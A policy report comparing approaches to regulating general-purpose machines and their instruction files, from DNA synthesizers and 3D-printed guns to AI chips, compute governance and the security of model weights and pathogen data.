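# Regulating general-purpose machines or the instructions they run

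## Machines, instruction files and the places a rule can attach

What a general-purpose machine produces depends almost entirely on the instructions someone gives it. Examples include computers, DNA synthesizers, which build DNA molecules to a sequence the user supplies, and 3D printers, which build solid objects in layers from a digital design. These machines are hard to regulate because a device that helps to make a vaccine or a prosthetic hand can also make part of a virus or a pistol if it is given a different file. Some lawmakers have restricted the machine, some have restricted the file, and some now want the machine to check the file before running it. Opponents of all three approaches would leave both the machine and the file unregulated and punish people who do harm. The same choice has come up for artificial intelligence, where the machines are data-centre chips and the file is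 a trained model.

In this report, an executor is a general-purpose machine that carries out whatever instructions it receives. An instruction file is the digital file an executor runs, which may be source code, a DNA sequence, a printable design, or the numbers that make up an AI model.

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), one of the oldest accounts of the computer, explains why purpose plays no part in what an executor does. It divides the digital computer into three parts: a store, which holds the data and a "table of instructions"; an executive unit, which performs single operations such as an addition; and a control, which ensures that the machine carries out the instructions correctly and in the right order. One sample instruction, 6809430217, means that the machine should add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and put the result back in 4302;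 the final 17 is the code for the operation. The instruction would be the same in a payroll program and in a calculation of a bomb's yield.

Turing also concluded that, given enough storage, one digital computer with suitable programs can do the work of every special-purpose calculating machine, "considerations of speed apart". So there is no separate harmful computer for a government to ban. Speed still matters in practice. An old laptop with enough storage attached could in principle train a modern AI model, but it would take longer than a human lifetime. Where controls on AI chips work, they work by limiting what people can compute in a useful amount of time.

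The writer Cory Doctorow, who campaigns against restrictions on computers, put the regulator's difficulty more bluntly in a talk abstract reproduced in the Nebraska Library Commission's *Friday Video* (2012). He wrote that no known general-purpose computer can "execute all the programs we can think of except the naughty ones". A manufacturer can add software that refuses certain files, but that software is one more program on the same machine, and the owner may be able to remove it.

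The loss of purpose is easier to see in a 3D printer, which is a simpler device. *Security Implications of Malicious G-Codes in 3D Printing* (Rossel, Mladenov and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual workflow. The user makes or downloads a 3D model, which describes a shape. A program called a slicer cuts the shape into horizontal layers and turns each layer into G-code, a list of elementary commands. A typical line, "G1 X88.913 Y105.56 E.02426", moves the print head in a straight line to the given coordinates while pushing out a set amount of plastic. The printer's built-in software interprets each line and drives the motors. *Print Blocking Won't Work* (2026), a post by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, gives the example of a plain rectangular part that came to 173,490 such lines. EFF opposes checks on printers, so its conclusions need some care, but its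 description of a machine with "no overall idea of what it is printing" fits the engineering, because the printer receives a long list of movements rather than the model.

A DNA synthesizer takes a sequence, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, and assembles the matching molecule. *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices* (Carter, Yassif and Isaac, 2023), a study for the nonprofit security organisation Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes this as "printing" any sequence a user specifies, and credits the technology with speeding up diagnostics and vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic. A sequence reveals more than G-code does, since software can compare it with the genomes of known pathogens. But even a perfect match doesn't reveal the purpose of an order, because a terrorist might request the same sequence as a legitimate researcher. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the think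 tank Institute for Progress (IFP), gives the example of the US Centers for Disease Control, which built a synthetic version of the Ebola virus to test treatments faster.

### From design to harm

Several steps separate a dangerous design from an injured person, and a government can attach a rule at any of them. Each of these steps is a control point.

| Step | What happens there | A rule that could attach |
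|---|---|---|
| Author | Someone writes or designs the file | Secrecy rules for research |
| File | The design exists as data that its holder can copy | A ban on possessing or publishing it |
| Distribution | The file passes to other people | An export licence |
| Operator | Someone with access to a machine decides to run the file | A check on the customer, or a manufacturing licence |
| Machine | The executor runs the file | Limits on who may buy the machine, or a duty to check each job |
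| Product | A gun part, a length of DNA or a running program comes into being | Serial numbers, or rules on possession |
| Use | Someone does harm with the product | Ordinary criminal law |

Intervening at the early steps could prevent everything that follows, but it requires controlling information. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) classes data, algorithms and trained models as "easily shareable, non-rivalrous intangible goods". One person's copy takes nothing from anyone else's, and a single leak can supply everyone. Machines are physical, so officials can count and withhold them. At the last step, the law can target guilty users and leave the many harmless ones alone, but only after the damage is done. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) describes a similar sequence, the "Misuse Chain", and argues that early intervention,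 on the capability itself, becomes easier to justify as the possible harm grows and as defence at the other stages gets harder.

The gap between the last two steps varies widely. A malicious program can do damage as soon as it runs. Someone with pathogen DNA, as Carter and colleagues stress, would still have to assemble a full genome and "boot up" a working pathogen, which takes skill that a synthesizer doesn't provide. A control on the machine therefore matters more when there are fewer other obstacles to causing harm.

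It also matters who owns the machine. A laboratory that orders DNA from a commercial supplier sends its file to a firm that can read the order, look up the customer and refuse. A laboratory with a benchtop synthesizer, a device small enough for one laboratory to own and run, is both customer and operator, so no outside firm checks the order. Computing has the same division. A company can buy chips, or it can use a machine or a model over a network without possessing it, which is called remote access. With remote access, the owner of the data centre can ask questions.

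IFP and its research partners compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other possible control points in biology, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and preferred DNA for three reasons that also apply in other fields. Nearly every route to an engineered pandemic pathogen requires it. An order shows both what the customer wants and who the customer is. Only about 200 firms worldwide make gene-length DNA, most of them in a handful of countries. IFP is campaigning for mandatory screening, meaning checks on an order and its customer before a machine makes anything, so the ranking comes from an interested party. The criteria are still sensible, and the consumer 3D printer does badly on at least two of them, because a gunsmith can use other tools and a G-code file reveals little.

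### The four cases

Cryptography, the scrambling of messages so that only the intended reader can recover them, is the oldest of the four. The United States long required strong encryption products to have an export licence, which is government permission to send an item, file or technical knowledge to a foreign country or person. The case tests whether a state can slow the spread of something that people can copy at no cost.

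People can make guns at home with a cheap, privately owned machine, the 3D printer. The world had about 30,000 3D printers in 2012 and has over 3 million now, according to an industry estimate in ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026). In May 2026, New York passed a law that could require new printers to carry software or hardware that blocks files judged to be gun parts. California has since enacted its own version. According to Udinmwen's *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (2026), it exempts existing machines, and its main requirement cannot take effect until the standards body ASTM acts.

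In DNA synthesis, screening happens mostly at the supplier, and for years it was voluntary. Under a White House policy of 5 November 2026, recipients of federal life-science money must buy only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. The policy also covers benchtop machines, which must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. It does not cover privately funded buyers, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* urges Congress to close that gap.

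Governments have gone furthest in restricting the executor itself with AI chips. In October 2022 the United States barred sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI, and it revised the rules a year later. Customers who may not buy these chips can still rent them through cloud computing, and Sastry and colleagues describe customer checks as a proposed fix for that loophole.

### Training and running a model

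Current AI models are neural networks. Each has weights, often many billions of numbers, that determine how the network turns an input into an output. To train a model, a developer chooses the network's general form, feeds it vast amounts of text, images or other data, and has a computer adjust the weights repeatedly until the outputs improve, so nobody writes the weights directly. Running the model, or inference, means applying the fixed weights to a new input, for instance to produce the next word of an answer.

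Both stages use compute, the computing power needed to train or run a model, which engineers count in arithmetic operations. The compute needed for training depends on the number of weights in the network, the amount of data, how often the developer reuses that data, and the training method. Sastry and colleagues describe training on clusters of thousands of specialised chips. Using the finished model once takes far less compute than training it, but so many people were using models by 2024 that, according to Sastry and colleagues, running them already took up most AI compute.

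The designer of a printed gun works on an ordinary computer and needs the printer only at the end. AI requires the expensive machine twice, first to produce the instruction file, which contains the model's weights, and then to run it. A government that controls large stocks of chips can therefore act before the dangerous file exists, which is not possible in the gun or cryptography case. Once training is over, the weights can be copied, stolen or published like any other file, and the controls on training no longer restrict them. Running the weights also requires chips, which gives the government a second chance to act. That chance is weaker against somebody who wants to run only a few copies, but serving millions of users or running a great many copies at once again requires a large number of chips.

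Any scheme that relies on inspecting files has a further problem with AI, because model weights, unlike a design for a pistol frame, are themselves general-purpose. The same weights will draft a letter or help with an attack on a computer network, depending on what the user types. In effect, the instruction file becomes a second executor, which takes its instructions in plain language. A checker that looked only at the weights would have nothing like a pathogen's genome to search for, so checks on AI tend to examine either how much compute went into training or what individual users ask. Compute is an imperfect proxy for danger, however. Sastry and colleagues themselves point out that specialised systems have shown impressive abilities in some domains with much less compute than the largest models use.

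### Four measures

Whether anyone has ever broken a control is a poor test of how well it works. Nearly every control in history would fail that test, including door locks. The lack of a known breach can also mislead. IFP knows of no case in which anyone has used synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon, but that may be because screening deters people, because few have tried, or because the remaining laboratory work is too hard. This section therefore judges controls by four measures.

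The delay a rule gains is the time between when a capability would have spread without it and when it did spread. The first date is always an estimate, which is a weakness of the measure. But delay was a stated aim of the cryptography controls. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an expert committee's study, lists as a primary purpose "to delay the spread of strong cryptographic capabilities". A rule with that aim can succeed even if it eventually collapses. The value of the delay depends on what people do with it. IFP wants time for vaccines, antibody treatments and protective equipment to reach billions of people, and the delay won't serve that purpose if nobody builds those defences.

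The share of the channel covered is the fraction of routes from file to product to which the rule applies. The benefit is not proportional to this share. In IFP's modelling, raising coverage from 10% to 20% of DNA suppliers changes almost nothing, but the benefit rises quickly past 50–60%, and the target is 80%. The protection at a given share also depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose that a share *c* of suppliers screen, that screening never misses, and that a malicious buyer picks a supplier at random for each order. One order gets through with probability 1 − *c*, or 20% when *c* is 0.8. If the buyer can keep ordering after refusals, the chance of at least one success in *n* orders is 1 − *c*ⁿ, which is 67% after five orders and 89% after ten. If the police stop the buyer after the first refusal, the chance stays at 20%. IFP's target therefore depends on reporting and deterrence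 as much as on refusal, and on buyers being unable to tell which suppliers screen.

A determined person needs money, skill and time to evade a control, and must accept some risk. EFF argues that skilled users would work out how to alter a gun design so that a printer's checker misses it, after which anyone able to print a gun today could download the altered version. If that is right, a control on files should be judged by how difficult it is for the second person to evade, and that difficulty may be close to zero. A control on physical things such as chips is different, because each additional chip takes roughly as much effort to smuggle as the one before.

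The burden on lawful users consists of fees, waiting, lost privacy and refusals of harmless jobs, such as making a film prop that resembles a firearm. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* calls the conflict between preventing misuse and allowing legitimate use the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" and treats it as unavoidable for any intervention. But the size of the burden can change. IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost of checking a DNA customer from $14.04 to $1.18.

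A control has worked if it delayed the harm long enough to matter, covered enough of the channel that evaders could not easily avoid it, and placed a reasonable burden on lawful users. No formula combines these measures, and people who agree on every one may still disagree about the rule because they differ on how bad the harm would be.

The four camps also differ on where to intervene. Those who would control the machines, including Sastry and colleagues, argue that scarce physical equipment is the only part of the chain a government can reliably count and withhold. Those who would control the files argue that the dangerous knowledge is in the design, so a state should stop it from spreading even where the machines are everywhere. Others would check each file at the machine, as Wormuth argues for DNA orders, to intervene "where digital ideas become physical reality" and let everything harmless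 through. The last camp, whose best-known voice is Doctorow (2011) in *The Coming War on General Computation*, would control neither machines nor files. It argues that such rules cripple useful machines without stopping determined people, and that the law should target the harmful act instead.

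## The case for controlling the machines

Sastry and colleagues argue for regulating AI through its hardware partly because a regulator who acts only when people use models will miss many of the users. Weights are easy to copy, and a few dozen chips may be enough to run them. Even one group with one copy could cause some of the worst harms, for example by designing a new pathogen and sharing the design. Sastry and colleagues accept that governments usually penalize harm after it happens, and they recommend acting in advance only where the damage could be too large for anyone to compensate.

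Training a leading model is much harder to hide. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) estimates that the compute used to train leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, so that training now resembles heavy industry. Sastry and colleagues call compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", and say it comes from "an extremely concentrated supply chain".

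### Four properties of AI chips

AI chips are detectable because a large training cluster is an industrial site. Tens of thousands of chips fill buildings the size of several football fields, draw tens of megawatts, and need cooling, permits and a heavy grid connection. Satellite images will show most such sites but not what the chips inside are doing, and most large data centres do mainly ordinary computing, so someone still has to question the owners. Sastry and colleagues also concede that a state could put a data centre underground, at extra cost.

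Chips, unlike published algorithms, are excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep other people from using it. A chip that is busy with one job also can't do another at the same time, whereas any number of people can use a published algorithm at once.

Chips are also easy to measure. Officials can count them, and each type has a known speed, memory and rate of exchanging data with other chips, so a purchase list gives a fair idea of what the buyer could train. A list of researchers can't be used this way, because citation counts are a poor guide to what a scientist will produce next. Civil liberties also rightly limit what a government may do to control people's work.

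A few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020. It depends on machines that print extremely fine patterns with ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes them. Nvidia, which designs chips and has others manufacture them, held over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. These shares can change, but a rival supply chain would be slow to build because ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

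The burden on lawful users could be small. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so a rule could exempt phones, laptops and games consoles. They worry more about the regulator, which could cut off compute that much of the economy needs. A government could use that power to suppress dissent or protect favoured companies.

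### The size of a large training run

A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips in a cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second is a reasonable assumption. At that speed, a single chip would need 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 8,000 years, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Finishing in 90 days (7.8 million seconds) would take about 32,000 chips.

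That is hard to hide. According to Sastry and colleagues, a server with eight of these chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 4,000 servers would need about 41 megawatts before cooling, as much as tens of thousands of American homes use. At the rental price they used in 2024, about $5.60 per chip-hour, the project would cost roughly $390 million. Anyone who wanted to keep it secret would have to spend months concealing the building, the power supply, the deliveries and the money.

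A developer could make the run less conspicuous by spreading it over a full year, which would take only about 8,000 chips and 10 megawatts, and fewer chips still if they were faster. A regulator can also easily set a reporting threshold too high. The executive order required owners to report any cluster with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations a second, but 32,000 H100s reach only about a third of that. A developer willing to lie about the training run could therefore have built the cluster without declaring it.

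### Checking what the chips have done

Counting chips shows what an owner could train, but a rule on training also needs a way to find out what the owner did train. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out such a scheme, with a title that refers to a language model called Chinchilla. It has three parts:

1. The chip's firmware, its built-in control software, saves a copy of whatever part of the model's weights is in memory at random moments. The owner keeps the copy. The inspector gets only a hash, a short fingerprint that no other set of weights would produce.
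2. The owner keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. Inspectors test whether that transcript would really have led to the fingerprinted weights, and then whether the run broke a rule.
3. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can train on a secret stockpile. Inspectors examine a random sample of each owner's chips for missing units and signs of tampering.

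Inspectors need to check only a small sample of chips. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and the limit is about 10²⁵ operations. A run that exceeded the limit by another 10²⁵ operations within 30 days would occupy at least 3,800 chips, or 3.8% of the total. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of those 3,800 will have saved at least one. A randomly chosen chip then has about a 3.6% chance of carrying evidence of the run. The chance that *s* chips all carry none is 0.964ˢ, which falls to 10% at about 63 chips. So inspectors who check 63 chips a month, less than 1% of the stock over a year, would have about a 90% chance of catching the run.

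Shavit estimated that policing runs of this size across ten million faster chips worldwide would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 in 2021. The number of inspectors needed rises in proportion to the world's stock of chips, and steeply as the limit falls. To catch a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, inspectors would have to check about a quarter of all chips every year. The scheme also depends on solving problems that Shavit left open, including how to test a transcript without repeating the training, and how to tell AI training from climate modelling, which uses the same chips. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features.

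Later proposals would build more of the checking into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices that could prove that a set of chips had always followed a given rulebook, without revealing anything else about their use. A stricter version would refuse to run forbidden jobs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a module fitted beside the chip to report its location would take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that owners may have to replace insecure chips.

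Companies have begun to adopt a much simpler method that shows only where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem farther away. The weakness is that anyone who extracts the key can have another device answer in the chip's place.

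Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) reports that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its tracking software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips, which is about three clusters of the size in the example above. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country.

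Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require either location checks or audits for advanced chips sent abroad. By 4 December the bill had received the last approval it needed to be included in the annual defence bill, but it was not yet law (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Audits are the weaker method. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's text of March 2026 requires only "periodic" audits, and an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips beforehand.

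The chip industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him otherwise. Foster has an interest in saying so, but Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes his account easier to believe. Location tracking still falls far short of Shavit's proposal, because a chip's location does not show what the chip is training.

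### The nuclear precedent

Both Shavit and Sastry et al. cite nuclear weapons as evidence that a government can control a dangerous technology through its physical inputs. Controlling the designs didn't work. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began the Nth Country Experiment, asking physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a bomb from published literature. By 1967 they had a plutonium design that the laboratory's specialists considered workable.

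The courts did not help either. In 1979, in *United States v. Progressive*, the government persuaded a federal judge to stop a magazine from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The journalist Howard Morland had pieced the article together without access to secret documents. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar material, and the magazine published the article.

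But the Livermore physicists had no plutonium, and Morland's readers had no way to make a bomb. Producing the material takes either a reactor and a plant to process its fuel, or a plant with many centrifuges to enrich uranium. Under a treaty that took effect in 1970, the IAEA inspects such facilities in most of the world. Shavit credits this system with helping to hold the number of nuclear-armed states to nine while 33 countries use nuclear power. Sastry and colleagues add that no terrorist has ever used a nuclear weapon. It is hard to know how much of this the inspections achieved, since alliances and expense also kept many countries from trying.

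The system also leaked. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a contractor to the European enrichment industry, took centrifuge designs and lists of suppliers home to Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons in 1998. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, with parts from workshops in several countries. Khan had copied the equivalent of a design file, but Pakistan still needed years to get from the drawings to enriched uranium. Libya tried to buy a whole plant and still had no working one when it abandoned the effort in December 2003, soon after Western governments intercepted a shipment of parts.

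Chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment in one respect, which is that fewer companies can supply what is needed to make them. Sastry and colleagues count between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each item that the main group of nuclear exporters controls, but only one company at some steps in chipmaking. Someone who stole the drawings of ASML's machines would still be far from able to build one. But chips emit no radiation for border guards to detect, and they have far more legitimate buyers. Few organisations need enriched uranium, while companies buy AI chips by the million to run search engines, translation and chatbots. A hall full of AI chips therefore most likely belongs to an ordinary business, whereas an undeclared centrifuge hall is probably part of a weapons programme.

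The nuclear record also favours some machine controls over others. *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (Gallagher, Rand and colleagues, 2023) reviews attempts to control such technologies during and after the Cold War. Refusing to sell "slowed but rarely stopped" determined states, and it pushed them to develop their own versions. Agreements that let countries have the technology in return for accepting rules and inspection were weaker than some people wanted, but they lasted longer and worked better. This supports something like Shavit's inspections much more than it supports an export ban.

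### Circumvention and delay

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the London think tank, objects that "any single point of control will be circumvented", because smugglers move chips and developers learn to do more with less compute. It proposes adding thresholds on training compute, limits on what users may ask of a model, and identity checks on cloud customers. Two of these three also depend on knowing who is using large numbers of chips. The objection is therefore a much stronger argument against relying on export bans alone than against controlling machines in general. Chatham House also accepts that the bans have probably limited the compute available to Chinese companies.

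Sastry and colleagues concede most of the point about circumvention. They suggest that controls on compute may be about "influencing not whether but *when*" a capability becomes available. Delay is a reasonable aim, and Libya shows that it can succeed. But it is also a convenient aim, because defenders of almost any control that eventually fails can claim it caused some delay. To make the claim testable, they would have to say in advance how much time they expect to gain.

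How long controls on large clusters stay useful depends on the danger they are meant to prevent. If the worst risks come from whichever models are most advanced at the time, the controls stay useful for as long as those models need large clusters. If the danger is a fixed ability, such as designing a pathogen, the protection ends once ordinary hardware is enough to train a model that has it. The protection can also end immediately if someone releases the weights of such a model. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that nuclear weapons offer no parallel to this danger.

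## The case for controlling the files

Some people would restrict the file containing a model's weights because controls on training come too late once anyone can download it. They also make an argument that applies equally to 3D printers and DNA synthesizers: millions of people own machines that could make something dangerous, but very few ever will, and only a small number of files would let them do so. If the law covers only those files, a school with a 3D printer or a company with a data center can keep using its machines as before.

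This argument from narrow targeting is strongest where a file has a single use. In 2026 the Colorado General Assembly considered a bill on digital instructions for firearms that covered only potentially working guns and their components, not film props. Biosecurity researchers make a similar argument about AI. *AI and biosecurity* (2024), a paper in the journal *Science*, concluded that "only a narrow set of advanced biological models" needed oversight at the time. These were trained on biological data with very large amounts of compute, or with less compute but on especially sensitive data.

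General-purpose weights fit the argument less well, because almost everyone who uses them has a harmless purpose. But most of them don't need the file, because remote access is enough. Controlling the file mainly burdens people who need their own copy, such as scientists who study a model's internal workings or hospitals that can't send patient records to an outside company.

A rule that controls files can work in three ways. The holder can keep the file secret, an authority can decide who may receive it, or the law can punish people who publish it.

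### Secrecy before release

A file stays secret only if its holder wants to keep it private, and secrecy works best when there are few copies and few people can reach them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), made the first full case for treating AI this way. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND calls the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI company because someone who steals them avoids that expense. The thief needs only the model's general design, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it, which costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words).

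RAND also considers model weights easier to guard than a company's other secrets. Many engineers need to know a model's design and can remember it, but nobody can memorise terabytes of weights, and most staff can use a model through an interface without having access to the file. A company can also limit how fast data leaves the systems that hold the weights. At one megabit a second, a one-terabyte file would take about 93 days to transfer, compared with 40 seconds for a five-megabyte design file.

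RAND's most urgent recommendations include gathering all copies of the file onto a few monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. To see why the number of people matters, suppose each person with access has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the file in a given year, through malice or carelessness. If 50 people have access, the chance of a year without a leak is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%. If 5,000 people have access, it is less than 1%.

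Even a careful company can't yet keep out every attacker. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of a RAND report by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, lists 38 distinct methods of attack. RAND judged in 2024 that companies could not protect an internet-connected model from the most capable states, and that the necessary defences might take five years to develop. At least one leading model had already leaked by 2024. RAND also saw no value in guarding copies of a model whose weights are already public.

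Secrecy also loses value as training gets cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, reports that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued and nothing else changed, a $78 million training run would cost about $430,000 five years later. A company can slow its rivals by also keeping its methods secret, but methods are much harder to contain than weights because an employee can reveal one in conversation. At the strictest of the report's five security levels, a company might have to restrict its researchers' travel.

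In 2024 the RAND researcher Sella Nevo defended the expense of securing model weights by pointing to future models rather than existing ones. He told VentureBeat, in *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, that it was "eminently plausible" that models would matter greatly to national security within two years. His timing was about right. According to the Belfer Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, the president set up a voluntary government review of advanced models before release in June 2026, out of concern that they could help with cyberattacks.

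### Licensing transfers

Keeping a file secret works poorly when many outsiders have good reason to use it. A licensing system gives some of them access, but officials must be able to define the file, check who receives it and stop recipients from passing it on.

American export law deals with the first two tasks. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) explains that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of civilian items with military uses. An item that is not on the list may still need a licence because of its recipient or intended use. Before BIS adds an emerging technology, it must consider whether other countries are developing it, how a control would affect American developers, and how well the control would limit the technology's spread. Cremean concludes that many controls on AI software would not limit its spread effectively, and that any new ones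 should be narrow. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that covered the weights of advanced unpublished models, but it abandoned the rule four months later.

Biosecurity researchers have extended the idea from weights to data. Developers use data on pathogens to train models that can design sequences, so the data is an ingredient of an instruction file. Some developers already leave virus data out of training, but as long as that data is online, an outsider can fine-tune their models on it, which means training them further. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Axios, in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), that "legitimate researchers should have access" to such data, but that nobody should post it where people can download it anonymously.

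*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, including Pannu, 2026) collects early evidence for both halves of this argument. The developers of ESM3, a model that generates proteins, left viral proteins out of its training data, and it did noticeably worse on virus-related tests. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect complex organisms, and it was poor at predicting how mutations affect human viruses. When researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans, it became better at predicting the sequences of other human viruses and at identifying variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. These tests measure prediction, and a model that does well on them may still be unable to design a working virus.

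The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels:

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed access, with download limits and a record of users |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species or avoid detection | Users with a verified identity |
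| 3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and drugs | Approval of each use |
| 4 | Which changes make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains | Screening in advance, with the tightest security |

For the top two levels, Bloomfield and colleagues would use "trusted research environments", secure computer systems to which scientists bring their own code. The data stays inside, and only checked results come out. The scientists therefore have no copy to pass on, which solves the hardest problem of a licensing system. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way, though nobody has shown that it works for very large AI training runs. The Belfer Center recommends a similar model, the US National Institutes of Health's database of genetic and medical data, where users can work with the most sensitive records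 only in the cloud.

The rules would cover only newly created data. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write them and apply them to all scientists, including those without government grants. Scientists would have a guaranteed deadline for decisions and a right of appeal, because existing committees on genetic data can take months. Other countries would have to adopt similar rules, or the data would appear elsewhere.

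Nobody can recall old data, so the controls would leave it alone, but this may not weaken them much. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of part of a National Academies report, says that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. Much of the most useful dangerous data may not exist yet. Jaime Yassif of NTI would also focus on the very large datasets that scientists will produce in the coming years, but says it is still unclear how much data the controls would have to cover.

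Others have proposed similar controls. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would apply tiers to the software itself and verify its users. In August 2026 RAND listed nine measures against AI-enabled bioweapons, including limits on access to biological data. The list's lead author, Steph Guerra, told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that drug companies already keep much of their data private, so the greater worry is open data from universities and research institutes. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that developers could release biology models more freely if the data needed to make them dangerous were hard to obtain.

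The plan assumes that measurements of what viruses do are more dangerous than bare genetic sequences, though its own proposers question this. Some models already use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will survive and reproduce. If sequences turn out to be enough, the controls will come late, because most sequence databases are already public.

The outbreak exemption would also be hard to apply. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, proposes that expert panels lift restrictions during an outbreak. But *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) points out that scientists shared the first genome of the virus on 10 January 2020, two months before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. Within weeks, vaccine designers were using the kind of data that the top levels would restrict.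 A panel would have had to act before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. An automatic exemption would avoid waiting for a panel, but someone would have to define an outbreak in advance.

Nobody has measured how much time controlling the files would gain. BlueDot's *Build biological data access controls*, which supports such controls, says they "could buy meaningful time" but that no one is doing the research to confirm it.

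### Punishing publication

Secrecy fails if the person who holds the file wants everyone to have it. Cody Wilson, founder of the Texas company Defense Distributed, had put plans for a printable pistol online before the federal government stopped him. In 2018 he reached a settlement that let him publish gun files again, and New Jersey's attorney general, Gurbir Grewal, sued to block their release. The files would let "terrorists, domestic abusers, felons, fugitives, and juveniles" print untraceable weapons at home, Grewal said in the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *AG Grewal Files Lawsuit to Prevent Imminent Release of Printable-Gun Computer Files* (2018). He added, "Once Defendants open that Pandora's box, it can never be closed."

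New Jersey made it a crime that November to distribute such files, and in 2026 it extended the law to unlicensed people who possess them with intent to make a gun. Gun-control groups defend such laws as prevention. In *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms*, Monisha Henley of Everytown for Gun Safety told States Newsroom that lawmakers "have to focus on the source" rather than the symptoms.

Punishment works only if the state can find a publisher within reach of its courts, and if the courts accept that it may punish publication at all. It also helps if internet companies cooperate. Grewal wrote to Defense Distributed's web host, warning that the site would break the host's own rules. Wilson said he had blocked visitors from New Jersey from the site, but the state's lawyers found they could still open it. Grewal conceded that other sites might offer the same files, according to WPG Talk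 Radio's *3D printed guns the height of insanity, NJ attorney general says*. Versions of the files had been online for years.

Prosecutions may also be rare. To estimate the cost of the Colorado General Assembly's (2026) bill, its staff counted convictions under an existing law against 3D-printing a gun frame without a serial number. They found one in three years and expected few or none under the new law. Someone who shares a file therefore runs little risk of prison, though the figure doesn't show whether the existing law deters people.

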